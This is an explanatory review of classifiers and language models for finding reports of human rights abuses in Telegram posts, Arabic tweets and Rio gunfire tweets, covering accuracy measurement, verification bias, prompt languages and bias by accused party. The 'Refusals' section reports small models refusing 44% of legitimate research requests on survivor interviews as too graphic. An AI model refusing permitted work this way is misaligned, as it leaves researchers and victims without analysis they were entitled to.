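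| BERT, with back-translation | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| BERT, with both | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

For the model with back-translation, the F2 calculation is:

F2 = 5 × 0.47 × 0.82 / (4 × 0.47 + 0.82) = 1.927 / 2.70 ≈ 0.71

Without extra training examples, BERT scored slightly lower on F2 than the crude keyword list. The keywords found about 29 of the 45 reports but flagged roughly 240 sentences. BERT flagged only about 33 sentences but found only 14 reports. With extra training examples made by back-translation, it flagged about 79 sentences and found 37 reports. An analyst would have had to read about 79 sentences instead of 3,139, and would have missed eight reports. If reports were rarer than in this test set, a larger share of the flagged sentences would be false alarms.

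The ChatGPT sentences helped much less, but the comparison is uneven because there were only 510 of them, against 1,140 back-translations. They raised XLM-RoBERTa's F2 from 0.34 to 0.49 and lowered RuBERT's from 0.38 to 0.34. The researchers thought generated sentences might still be useful in languages that translation software handles badly.

Later evidence also favours simple methods over generated text. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared 11 ways of adding training examples on seven collections of text. The hardest collection had 28 emotions, the rarest with only three training examples. Its average F1 was 0.18 with no additions, 0.28 with back-translation and 0.29 with the best method, which mostly reused real examples. Six methods that used a language model to write new examples scored between 0.20 and 0.26. Inoshita found that the generated text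 tended to drift away from the category it was supposed to illustrate. The language models were small, with eight billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the strongest current models.

Inoshita's results also suggest when adding examples is worth trying. With back-translation and the other simple methods, emotions with fewer than 20 training examples stayed at an F1 of zero or close to it, while those with more than 250 did well even without added examples. The gains came between those two sizes, and the 228 Telegram reports fall in that range. A monitoring group with a dozen examples of some abuse should expect little from back-translation and would do better to look for more real cases.

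### What the classifier got wrong

Reports of civilian killings were the easiest for the classifier to find. A typical report that it found named a town, said that a man and a woman had died near their home and blamed enemy shelling.

The classifier most often missed reports of destroyed buildings. In one missed sentence, the writer reported that the invaders had shelled the city of Sloviansk and that a local market was in the area under fire. In another, the writer described the horror of seeing two dozen houses reduced to rubble. Neither sentence mentions a death, and the second doesn't mention an attack, though it sounds more like an eyewitness account. The researchers suggested letting the classifier see the rest of the post, as the annotators could.

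False alarms mostly came from sentences that mentioned death or violence in general terms. One listed constitutional reform, the independence of the courts, torture and domestic violence as topics that readers could find covered elsewhere. The researchers' efforts to make up for the rarity of positive examples may have made this problem worse, because all 1,650 sentences they added were positive. These showed the model many more ways of reporting a killing but included no sentences that mention killing without reporting one. Pilankar and colleagues had trouble with similar sentences in English.

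The researchers recommended adding such examples. The easiest source is the classifier's own false alarms, which analysts have to read anyway. Once an analyst has marked a flagged sentence as a false alarm, it can serve as a "no" example in the next round of training.

### Only 45 positive test sentences

All the recall figures rest on 45 sentences, so a single sentence changes recall by more than two percentage points. Standard 95% confidence intervals are about 0.69 to 0.91 for recall (37 of 45) and about 0.36 to 0.58 for precision (37 of 79). These ranges are somewhat too narrow, because the 45 sentences came from only 25 posts, and sentences from the same post tend to be similar.

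Back-translation clearly helped. It raised the number of reports one model found from 14 to 37, far more than chance would explain, and more than doubled the recall of the other two. Multilingual BERT had slightly higher recall than RuBERT (0.82 against 0.80), but the difference was one sentence. The researchers were surprised that a model trained specifically for Russian did worse, and suggested that the back-translated Russian had picked up traces of the intermediate languages. That may be so, but a difference this small hardly needs an explanation.

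The test set is even less useful for measuring how well the classifier finds particular abuses. Its 45 sentences were spread over four types, so at least one type had no more than 11. A group that wanted to know how well the classifier finds reports of torture would have to collect its own test sentences.

### Posts that nobody checked twice

The other weakness is how the researchers chose posts for a second look. They took all the posts in which the first annotator had marked something and an equal number of randomly chosen posts in which that annotator had marked nothing. They also added any other post in which an early version of their classifier had flagged a sentence. The remaining posts kept the first annotator's "no" on every sentence.

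The measured recall is too high because the labels are most complete for the kinds of report that the classifier is good at finding. If the first annotator overlooked a real report but the early classifier flagged it, two people looked at it again and probably changed the label to "yes". Any later classifier that found the report then got credit for it. If the early classifier missed it too, the label stayed "no" unless the random sample happened to include the post. With the label still "no", the final classifier was scored as correct if it also missed the report.

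Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that doctors who confirm only the positive results of a test will overestimate its sensitivity, the medical word for recall. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those 40 have cancer. Among those who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if they are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then caught only 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%.

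The Telegram study should be less distorted than that, since a person read every sentence at least once. But the second look raised the number of positive sentences from 228 to 273, so at least 45 of the final positives, about one in six, were first labelled negative. Some of these were probably borderline sentences in posts that already contained a marked one. Others may have been oversights, and the posts that got no second look may contain more. If the test set held ten further reports that both the annotators and the best model missed, the model's recall would be 37 out of 55, or 0.67. Overlooked reports can also make precision look too low, because a classifier that correctly flags one is counted as raising a false alarm.

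The random sample gives only a little protection. It included at most 228 posts, because the first annotator marked only 228 sentences. Even if it contained no missed reports, up to about 1.3% of the unmarked posts could still contain one, at the 95% confidence level. That is nearly 40 posts, compared with 115 labelled positive in the final data. Correcting the figures afterwards is also risky when the sample contains only a few misses. In the cancer example, finding three cancers among the 40 instead of five would raise the corrected figure from 57% to 69%.

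Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to check a sample of the posts the classifier flagged. To measure recall, people have to search the posts it did not flag, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out. If one unflagged post in 1,000 is a missed report, someone will have to read about 30,000 unflagged posts to find 30 missed reports.

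A cleaner design would have two people label every sentence in the test set without using any classifier. If reports were as common as in the Telegram test set, they would need to label about 28,000 sentences to find 400 reports, enough to measure a recall of 0.82 to within about four percentage points. At ten seconds a sentence, each person would read for roughly 78 hours, and much of the text would be about people being killed.

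## Can a general-purpose language model do the job in any language?

A group that trains its own classifier has to repeat much of the work when it turns to a new war or language, or widens its definition of what to look for. A group that prompts a large language model instead can start sorting posts the same day and revise its definition by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

### Instructions in place of training

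*Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* uses a prompt that gives the model the role of a system for detecting human rights violations and the task of deciding whether a post mentions one. The prompt includes a non-exhaustive list of violent acts, from killing civilians to torture. Two of its three examples are labelled "yes": a post about five people killed in a strike on a house in Mykolaiv, and one about Russian aircraft hitting a swimming pool in Mariupol where there were pregnant women and mothers with small children. The third, a statement calling for the removal of Ukraine's government, is labelled "no". The prompt also has a rule exempting military objects such as an airbase, followed by an instruction to reply with only the label.

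These examples leave a lot out. Both "yes" posts concern attacks on Ukrainian cities, and the "no" post reports no violence at all. None of them describes abuse by Ukrainian forces. None discusses killing without reporting a killing, although such posts caused most of the false alarms from the classifier trained in 2023.

Examples can also shift a model's errors in ways the user did not intend. In a May 2025 test by Nemkova and colleagues, adding examples to GPT-4's English prompt raised its precision from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered its recall from 0.92 to 0.79. A group worried about missing reports would have done better without the examples. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave small open-weight models short notes on violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon from ACLED, a project whose researchers record and categorise political violence around the world.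 With three examples in the prompt, one model, OLMo 2, mistook battles for attacks on civilians more often than the reverse, by 1.6 percentage points. With five examples, the gap was 10.4 points.

The wording of the definition matters too. Suppose a resident of Darsa writes, "They burned down my uncle's house. They say he hid fighters." The rule about military objects does not settle whether this is a "yes", because a house that soldiers accuse someone of using is a much less clear case than an airbase. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) met the same difficulty in news reports of political violence in Pakistan. They gave Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, a published set of definitions for 12 kinds of event. The model identified only 46% of the government attacks on civilians and classified another 24% as attacks on armed groups.

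Tai and Li read some of the errors and found that they were partly due to inconsistent human labels. Researchers had given opposite labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, so no change to the prompt could have made the model agree with both.

Other errors came from the definitions and were easier to fix. The original wording let a model classify any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture as an assassination. Tai and Li added a requirement that the report indicate someone had singled out the victim, and rewrote the vague "other" category. On fresh reports, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The new wording also helped a second model, Gemma 4. But in a separate task on political speeches and statements, a change that helped Gemma made Llama worse, so a group that switches models has to retest its prompt.

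### Six models and 78,000 labels

The cross-lingual study, published in October 2025, used 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian and 1,000 English news items. Half of each set reported violations, and the news items that did came from HRDsAttack, the collection of articles about attacks on human rights defenders. Professional translators put the prompt into other languages, and native speakers checked their work.

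For the Telegram posts, the researchers used prompts in English, Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese, Lingala and Burmese. For the news, they replaced Ukrainian with Arabic and Hindi. Lingala is spoken in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Burmese in Myanmar, and developers have far less text to train models on in either language than in English. The researchers ran six models on all 13 combinations of text source and prompt language, which produced 78,000 labels.

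| Model | Mean F1 across prompt languages | Standard deviation | Prompt languages with significantly different answers from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.01 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2 of 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 5 of 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.15 | 6 of 6 |

On a set where half the items are positive, a program that answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 0.67. Llama and Mistral scored no better than that. GPT-4.1 mini scored only slightly better, but unlike a program that flags everything, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the negative items and missed about 45% of the reports.

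The three best models missed between 28% and 35% of the reports and wrongly flagged between 5% and 8% of the other items. They were about five times as likely to miss a report as to wrongly flag another item, although the researchers called these errors balanced. The researchers measured balance as the average gap between the two error rates. From these figures, the gap should be at least 0.20 for each of the three models, but their table gives values from 0.02 to 0.14.

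They also wrote that the better models kept their recall above 0.85 with prompts in Lingala or Burmese. That is hard to reconcile with the other results. Gemini's F1 with those prompts was 0.80. If its recall had been 0.85, its precision would have been about 0.76, and it would have wrongly flagged about 27% of the negative items. The reported miss rates imply a recall of 0.65 to 0.72, which fits the F1 scores much better.

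The models handled explicit posts well. They agreed in every prompt language on a report that Russian shelling in Kharkiv had killed four people and injured 30. One of the posts they misclassified in every prompt language said only that a missile strike had also hit the Zaporizhzhia region. Indirect language caused similar problems in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), which tested models on interviews. People usually described hunger plainly, but often only hinted at discrimination or threats to their safety because speaking openly could be dangerous, and the models were weaker on those topics. Frightened people posting in public have the same reason to be vague.

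### Prompts in Lingala, posts in Russian

The researchers concluded that the better models work across languages, but they changed only the language of the instructions. The posts stayed in Russian and Ukrainian and the news in English, so the study did not test the models on posts in languages such as Lingala or Burmese.

Reading such posts is the harder part for a monitoring group. A group watching eastern Congo can write its instructions in English or French, but the posts it collects may mix Lingala with French, use local names for armed groups and spell words as they sound. Translating Russian posts into Lingala would not adequately test whether a model can read posts like these. Zaghouani (2026) argues in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* that multilingual tests need texts originally written in each language, because translated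 texts carry over assumptions from the source language. A translated Telegram post, for example, would still describe a Ukrainian town in the style of a Ukrainian news channel.

Even the narrower finding about prompts needs qualifying. Claude's answers under the translated prompts differed from its answers under the English one by a statistically significant margin in five of six languages, and DeepSeek's did in all six. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose label changed and checks whether the changes went mostly in one direction. They still described both models as stable because they considered the differences too small to matter in practice, and the average F1 scores barely changed.

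But similar averages can hide many changed labels. If a new prompt turned 60 answers from "yes" to "no" and another 60 from "no" to "yes", McNemar's test would find no difference between the prompts. All four of the better models gave the right label under every prompt for only 343 of the 1,000 Telegram posts, and the two weakest did so for 53. The simplest precaution is to use one prompt in one language for every post, so that a difference between two regions cannot come from different instructions.

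Nemkova and colleagues' scores don't support their May 2025 conclusion that Russian prompts generally worked better than English ones on Russian posts. Across ten comparisons, the English prompt had the higher F1 in four, the Russian prompt had it in two, and four were ties. Some small models were extremely sensitive to the prompt's language, though. When given no examples, Mistral 7B found 8% of the reports with an English prompt and 83% with a Russian one.

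### Alignment or size?

The researchers attributed their results to "alignment, not scale", meaning the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of this training from that of size. The two unstable models had only seven and eight billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and both had also been trained to follow instructions. A test of the explanation would have to compare models of similar size with different amounts of such training.

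The study's division of models into commercial and open-weight is also misleading, because it counts DeepSeek-V3 as commercial although its weights are public. DeepSeek-V3 performed like Claude and Gemini, not like the two small open-weight models. The study therefore shows that two small models from 2023 and 2024 did badly, but it provides little evidence about open-weight models in general.

Small models can also do well after more training. Muki and Owolabi found that a version of Llama with three billion parameters put 69% of the events in Cameroon into the right category. After training on 81,104 of ACLED's African events, it got 96% right. But few monitoring groups have that many labelled examples, and a model trained on ACLED's notes would probably do worse on ordinary people's posts, because ACLED's staff write in a uniform style.

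### Where the 500 positive posts came from

*Detecting Human Rights Violations on Social Media during Russia-Ukraine War* (Nemkova, Ubani and colleagues, 2023) found only 115 posts that reported violations. The cross-lingual study cites it as the source of its Telegram data but used 500 such posts, so at least 385 must have come from somewhere else.

The October set most likely comes from the larger collection of 2.3 million unlabelled posts, with new labels. The May 2025 study used 1,000 labelled posts, 517 of them positive, and described them as a random sample. They cannot be a random sample of the original stream under the original definition, because only about 4% of the posts labelled in 2023 were positive. At that rate, finding 500 reports would have meant reading more than 13,000 posts. The October set also cannot be exactly the same 1,000 posts, because it has 500 negatives and the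 May sample had only 483.

Neither paper explains how the researchers found the extra positives. If they searched for words such as "shelling" and "killed", or used their old classifier, the test would contain too many obvious reports, and the miss rate on ordinary posts could be higher than the measured 28% to 35%. If the annotators instead used a broader definition than the prompt's, some of the models' errors may come from that mismatch. For example, the prompt does not mention the mistreatment of prisoners, which the 2023 annotators counted as a violation.

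### Refusals

All six models are now out of date. Stronger ones probably miss fewer reports, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published test of the strongest current models on social media posts that report violations. Studies from 2026 cover related tasks and mostly use smaller models. They found two problems worth checking for before any group relies on a newer model. Models sometimes refuse the task, and their labels can depend on who is accused.

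Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, used two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. The most common stated reason was that the material was too graphic, although the prompt presented the user as a researcher. The models almost always refused passages containing a racial slur, even when the speaker did not use it as an insult. Refusals left out up to 65% of what some of the men had said.

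A model may refuse less often when asked for a "yes" or "no" than when asked to discuss themes, but the cross-lingual study does not report a refusal rate. Even so, refusals are especially harmful in this work because the most graphic posts are often the most important. The software around the model can also hide refusals if it records every reply other than "yes" as a "no", since a refused account of torture then looks the same as a harmless post. A group should store refusals as a third result and have a person read those posts.

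### Who stands accused

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge the same act differently depending on the countries involved. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 fictional scenarios involving acts such as war crimes and attacks at sea. They gave each scenario to seven open-weight models twice, with the aggressor and victim swapped the second time. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity and defend each side. Another model scored the inconsistency between each pair of answers from 0 to 15.

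Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also tested invented countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, for comparison. All seven models were less consistent when the countries were real rivals. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 to 2.1 for one version of Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model. Much of Qwen's inconsistency came from rejecting the scenario as false for one country and accepting it for the other, which happened in 22% of the pairs. Answers about China and Taiwan were the least consistent, followed by those about Russia and Ukraine.

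These were legal questions in English, and labelling a post is a simpler task, but the same tendency could affect it. A model that rates an accusation against one government as implausible might answer "no" to a post that plainly makes it. The prompt can reduce this risk by asking whether the writer *states* that something happened, rather than whether it happened.

The prompt should also avoid asking whether an act was justified, because the answer may depend on the language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on invented cases in eight languages. The models accepted limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian.

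*BIPOLAR* (2025) compared how favourably models rated statements about Russia and Ukraine in relation to the war. Every model tested rated Ukraine more positively than Russia, for both good and bad events. It is unknown whether this difference affects how models label reports of violations. The cross-lingual researchers had Telegram data from channels on both sides and could have checked, but they did not break down errors by alleged perpetrator.

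Muki and Owolabi came closest to such a check, with mixed results. In Nigeria, Mistral's detection rate for attacks on civilians was 22.5 percentage points lower when state forces were the attackers than when other groups were. In Cameroon, OLMo's rate was 8.9 points higher for attacks by the state. These gaps don't prove that the perpetrator's name caused the errors, because soldiers and militias may attack civilians in different ways, and ACLED's notes may describe some attacks more clearly than others.

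When Muki and Owolabi replaced only the name of a group, for instance "police" with "unidentified armed group", the four general-purpose models changed between 11% and 13% of their labels for Cameroon. But neutral edits changed 7% of Gemma's labels and 27% of Llama's, so the changes after replacing names were within the range that neutral edits produced.

Loaded wording had a clearer effect, at least in Nigeria. Adding "unprovoked" to notes there changed 21% of the labels, and adding "using excessive force" changed 19%, compared with 4% for neutral edits. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since an unprovoked attack sounds less like a battle. But on social media, supporters of one side will call an attack unprovoked and supporters of the other will call it a response, so the model could give two accounts of the same event different labels.

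A group can run a small version of this test on a few hundred of its own posts by swapping the names of the alleged perpetrators and counting how many labels change. It can also make neutral edits to the same posts, such as changing a weekday, to see how often labels change when they shouldn't.

### Paid services and in-house models

A group that uses a paid service, such as Claude or Gemini, needs no special hardware but pays for every post it sends, which gives it a reason to filter by keyword first. A group that runs an open-weight model pays for the machines and for somebody to maintain them. Zhu and colleagues needed about 34 gigabytes of graphics memory for an eight-billion-parameter Llama and about six for a one-billion-parameter version. The larger open-weight models, which are the most likely to match the paid services, need far more.

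A group that runs a model in-house can keep the same version for years, whereas a company can replace or withdraw the model behind its service. If the number of flagged posts doubles in the month of a model change, the group can't tell whether the cause is a rise in violence or the new model unless it reruns old posts through the new model. Abboud and colleagues tested only open-weight models so that others could reproduce their results.

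Confidentiality is another reason to run a model in-house. Zhu and colleagues kept their interviews on university servers for this reason. Sending even public posts to an outside company shows it which accounts and events a human rights group is looking into. If the group also sends private messages or notes from witnesses, it reveals much more.

The cross-lingual researchers suggested a compromise in which an open-weight model does the first sorting and a paid one makes the final decision. This reduces costs, but any reports the first model misses never reach the second. If the first model finds 80% of the reports and the second finds 70% of those, the group ends up with 56% of the reports. The posts sent to the outside company are the ones the first model flagged, which are likely to be the most sensitive in the stream.

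## Have classifiers helped the organisations that used them?

A classifier can score well on labelled posts and still be of little use to a monitoring group, because analysts may already know about the events it finds or have no time to check them. Its value depends on how much more the group finds with it than it would have found without it. Researchers have described two deployments in enough detail to attempt that comparison: a reporting platform for Iraq that also searched Arabic tweets, and a tool that helped a Brazilian organisation find tweets about gunfire in Rio de Janeiro.

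### Ceasefire Iraq: a form and a classifier

UN investigators travelled to Iraq between December 2014 and February 2015 to look into abuses by Islamic State. For security reasons they could work only in the three Kurdish governorates in the north, where they mostly interviewed people who had fled. Puttick (2017), in *Eyes on the Ground*, gives this limited access as one reason for building a platform on which Iraqis could report abuses themselves. The charity Minority Rights Group and the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, which the charity had founded in 2014, built the platform on Ushahidi's free software. The European Union provided most of the money, and the University of Essex provided expertise in language technology.

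The platform, Ceasefire Iraq, collected information in two ways. The first was an online form in Arabic and English. It required a title, a description, a type of violation and a place. Optional questions covered the victim, the witnesses, the perpetrator, the motive and the consequences, and people could attach photos. A staff member checked that each report was plausible before it appeared on a public map without personal details.

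Partner organisations had their own accounts, so staff could tell reports by trained researchers from reports by the public. The first partner report arrived in February 2016. The platform opened to the public in late 2016, and Minority Rights Group's *MRG and Ceasefire launch Online Tool to enable ‘civilian-led monitoring’* (2017) announced it the following February. Advertising on Facebook in selected parts of Iraq drew more than 20,000 likes, shares and comments in two weeks.

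The second way was a classifier that searched Twitter for people who described abuses without contacting any human rights organisation. Analysts could see every tweet it flagged, and the public site showed the latest 100. One flagged tweet compared Mosul to Hiroshima and accused the federal police of exterminating the people of three named places since dawn. An investigator could learn the city, the day and the alleged perpetrator from it, but could not identify any victims or tell whether the writer had seen anything.

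### Building the Arabic corpus

To collect training examples, the team searched Twitter for 237 Arabic words connected with violence. They then removed retweets, sexual adverts, tweets with emoticons and tweets of fewer than five words. These rules got rid of a lot of clutter but would also have removed a tweet as short as "They're shelling our street".

The search left 76,619 tweets. Five to ten paid online workers sorted each one into a category of violence, one of which was human rights abuse. The team kept the 20,151 tweets (about a quarter) on which the workers largely agreed.

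For the experiments in *An NLP-Powered Human Rights Monitoring Platform*, the developers discarded almost 4,000 more tweets. They gave each label a confidence score, the share of the workers' votes it had received, with more weight on the votes of workers who had proved reliable. They kept tweets scoring above 0.45. Of the remaining 16,292 tweets, 1,868 (11.5%) reported human rights abuse. The classifier was therefore trained and tested on tweets that people had found fairly easy to label, while on live Twitter it also had to classify ambiguous ones.

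Even these tweets were hard to separate, because the other categories included crimes, accidents and armed conflict, which people describe in much the same words as abuses. When the developers had a program divide the unlabelled tweets into two groups, about 94% of the abuse reports and 94% of the other tweets ended up in the same group.

The developers trained several kinds of classifier on 70% of the tweets and kept the rest for testing. Naive Bayes, the simplest, counts how often each word occurs in each category and treats the words as independent. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates the two categories by their weighted word counts. An LSTM is a neural network that processes the words in order and keeps a running memory of the earlier ones.

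| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| SVM, linear version | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| SVM, Gaussian version | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Best LSTM | 0.825 | 0.692 | 0.75 |

Naive Bayes found nearly every report of abuse, but three out of four tweets it flagged were not reports of abuse. The best LSTM was far more useful. On a test set with 565 reports, its scores correspond to finding about 391, missing about 174 and raising about 83 false alarms. The developers' headline figure of nearly 85% precision is for another version of the LSTM, which had 65% recall. Puttick had reported higher figures in 2017, 86% precision and 84% recall, but did not describe the test. The later figures are safer to rely on because the developers explained how they got them.

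### Trouble with dialect

Arabic is difficult for a classifier in ways that English mostly is not. Writers usually leave out short vowels, so the same letters can mean "he wrote" or "books", and a single word can carry several prefixes and suffixes. The developers used software to reduce each word to its dictionary form or stem, which cut the number of different words by more than half. They hoped this would make patterns easier to learn.

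Reducing words to their dictionary forms or stems made the results worse. The linear SVM had an F1 of 0.63 on the words as people had typed them, 0.44 on dictionary forms and 0.37 on stems. The developers read the tweets that the classifiers had got wrong and found that most were in dialect, the Arabic that people speak at home. The word-analysis software was built for Modern Standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official speeches, and often failed on dialect.

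This pattern of errors is bad for a monitoring group. When a news agency reports an air strike in standard Arabic, analysts would probably hear about it anyway. A resident describing the same street in Iraqi dialect may be the only source, and seems more likely to be missed. The published scores don't separate standard Arabic from dialect, so the size of the gap is unknown. The developers responded by starting to build separate models for different dialects.

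### The field test

The developers also tested the classifier on live tweets. An expert checked a random sample of 200 that it had flagged and confirmed that 157 of them (78.5%) reported an abuse. Given the sample size, the true precision probably lies between about 72% and 84%.

Precision fell by only about four points, although real reports are usually rarer in a live stream than in a test set. The tweets reaching the classifier therefore probably contained about the same share of real reports as the test set, which would make sense if they had first passed through the same violence-word filter.

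Nobody investigated whether the abuses described in the 157 tweets had happened, and several tweets may have described the same abuse. The expert saw only tweets that the classifier had flagged, which may have encouraged agreement with it. Nobody checked unflagged tweets, so the classifier's recall in live use is unknown.

### Who found what?

By late 2019, people had submitted more than 3,000 reports to Ceasefire Iraq. The developers wrote that these had contributed to four publications, including one on violence against Syrian refugee women in the Kurdistan region and one on threats to Iraqi activists.

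The 3,000 reports and the publications are evidence that the form was useful. Civilians and partner organisations wrote the reports, and the developers did not count flagged tweets among them. Puttick expected that staff would be able to convert flagged tweets into reports, but nobody has published how many reports, if any, began that way, or named a case that analysts learned about from the classifier.

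The timing also supports this. In July 2017, when people had already submitted more than 800 reports, Puttick wrote that the team was still building the classifier into the site. The launch announcement that February had advertised social media mining as part of the platform, and the University of Essex's *An alternative use for social media* also describes the project as a way of gathering reports from social media and text messages.

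Even the form deserves only part of the credit. Asuda, an Iraqi women's organisation, had recorded violence against women for two years before its researchers began entering cases on the platform. *A Rising Tide*, one of the four publications, covers such violence from 2014 to 2016, so much of the work behind it must have taken place before the platform received its first report. Another is *Eyes on the Ground* itself, which is mainly about the monitoring method. Minority Rights Group's *Ceasefire Project* page quotes an earlier evaluation that credited the group's bulletins on Iraq partly to information from local partners and their networks of monitors.

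In *Evaluation Report*, Galal (2020), an independent evaluator, assessed the next phase of the work, from 2017 to 2020. Galal interviewed staff and outside experts and read a selection of the reports, which were relevant and detailed. Galal called the reporting tool a great success in Iraq but did not discuss the classifier.

The evaluation states that 3,130 human rights defenders had uploaded reports, against a target of 200, but this is probably the number of reports. It counts only 281 defenders who had worked with the project directly and were monitoring violations, and 183 reached online who had submitted reports. The platform held 3,308 reports in November 2020 and had already passed 3,000 a year earlier, so it gained at most about 300 in that year. This is hard to reconcile with Galal's description of reporting as "very high".

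So the classifier's contribution is unknown. It may have alerted analysts to incidents or helped them to corroborate what they had heard elsewhere, but there is no published record of this. It would have been enough for staff to log how they first learned of each case that the charities followed up, whether from the form, a partner, the news or a flagged tweet.

The form remained available after the Iraq project ended. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *Ceasefire MENA Tool FAQs* describes a version covering the Middle East and North Africa, which the Centre was still inviting people to use in August 2026. Users now need an account, whereas anyone could report on the Iraq site without registering. Administrators still approve each report. The Centre names one concrete use, a 2020 submission to the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances that drew mainly on reports from the tool. The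 Centre's guide covers registration, approval and the public map but doesn't mention searching Twitter, so the classifier is probably no longer in use. There appears to be no public account of any decision to drop it.

### Gunfire in Rio de Janeiro

Fogo Cruzado ("crossfire") is a Brazilian organisation that records shootings and sends alerts to residents. It began in Rio in 2016, with early support from Amnesty International Brazil, because the authorities publish only monthly crime totals, without details of individual shootings. It records gunfire no matter who fires, so its database includes gang shoot-outs that may not be human rights violations in the strict sense. Analysts also note whether a police operation was under way and how many people were killed or injured.

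For *Into the crossfire*, Belisario, Hale and Rocher (2025) built a classifier for the Rio team and tested it during the analysts' ordinary work. At the time, the analysts watched Twitter for four search terms, along with local WhatsApp groups, Facebook pages, news sites and the organisation's own app. When someone tweeted about gunfire, an analyst replied publicly to ask when and where it had happened, then checked the event against other sources. The team recorded its sources for 150 events in February and March 2023. Twitter was a source for 68% of them, WhatsApp for 35% and the app for 5%, and some events had more than one source.

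The search term *tiro* caused most of the trouble. It means "shot", but also "I take" or "I remove", so a search for it brings up tweets about taking photos of friends or picking at nails. Another term, *tiroteio* ("shoot-out"), appears in the common saying "more lost than a blind man in a shoot-out". The analysts reduced the number of irrelevant tweets by looking only at those with a location in Rio, but most tweets have no usable location, so the filter also excluded many real reports.

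### Labels from seven years of replies

The researchers used the analysts' replies to tweets since 2016 as labels, so they didn't need to hire anyone to label thousands of tweets. If Fogo Cruzado's Rio account had replied to a tweet to ask about gunfire, they counted that tweet as a report. This gave them 36,241 examples. After cleaning the data and setting aside the most recent examples, they used 24,353 for training.

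Tweets that were not reports of gunfire were harder to identify. A tweet without a reply might still be a real report. The analyst may not have seen it, may already have recorded the shooting, or may have decided it was unsafe to contact the writer because of signs of a link to crime. Labelling all unanswered tweets from Rio as "no" would therefore have taught the model to reject real reports. Instead, the researchers drew the "no" examples at random from Portuguese tweets that contained the search terms but had no location data, since very few of these would be about actual gunfire. They took three for every report, for a total of 73,059.

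They used these examples to train BERTimbau, a version of BERT that had already learned Portuguese from millions of web pages. Next came a step known as self-training:

1. The first version of the model judged 199,015 unlabelled tweets from Rio. Researchers call such guesses pseudo-labels.
2. The researchers checked a sample of 80 pseudo-labels, spread across the range of the model's confidence.
3. They added the pseudo-labels to the original examples and trained a fresh model on everything.

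Training the model on tweets labelled by its first version lets it learn from tweets like those the analysts see. But the first version's mistakes can also become part of the training data, and a check of 80 tweets would catch only the common ones. Recall rose by only two percentage points and F1 by one.

The researchers trained the model on tweets from before 2023 and tested it on tweets from January to May 2023. If they had split the tweets at random, tweets about the same shooting could have ended up in both sets, which would have made the test tweets easier to recognise. Splitting by date also tests the model on new events and place names, which it has to handle in daily use.

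### Two tests and a simple rival

The first test measured how well the model predicted which tweets the analysts had answered. The second measured whether it could recognise reports of gunfire, including those the analysts had not answered. For the second test, Belisario read 1,211 tweets from April 2023 and corrected the labels of 147 that reported gunfire but had received no reply.

| Test | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
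|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets the analysts answered | Naive Bayes | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Tweets the analysts answered | BERTimbau | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Hand-checked reports | Naive Bayes | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Hand-checked reports | BERTimbau | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Precision looks poor in the first test partly because the test counted it as an error whenever the model flagged a real report that no analyst had answered. In the second, fairer test, BERTimbau missed 61 reports and raised 28 false alarms, which implies that the set contained about 470 reports. Almost a third of these had received no reply, so a tool could have brought many reports to the analysts' attention, though some would have concerned shootings they already knew about.

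Naive Bayes did surprisingly well, finding only about 40 fewer of the 470 reports than a neural network with 330 million parameters. The researchers thought this was because the tweets were short, averaging 16 words in the training data, and because a few words give the subject away. A group without the money or skills to train a neural network could still get useful results with a word-counting program and good examples. But the researchers cared most about missing as few reports as possible, so the neural network's 40 or so extra reports were a worthwhile gain.

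One person labelled the second test set. Belisario also labelled 300 tweets from the larger set without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with 285 of them. This check was better designed than the Iraqi field test because its sample included tweets the model had rejected, but it still relied on the judgement of one of the tool's creators.

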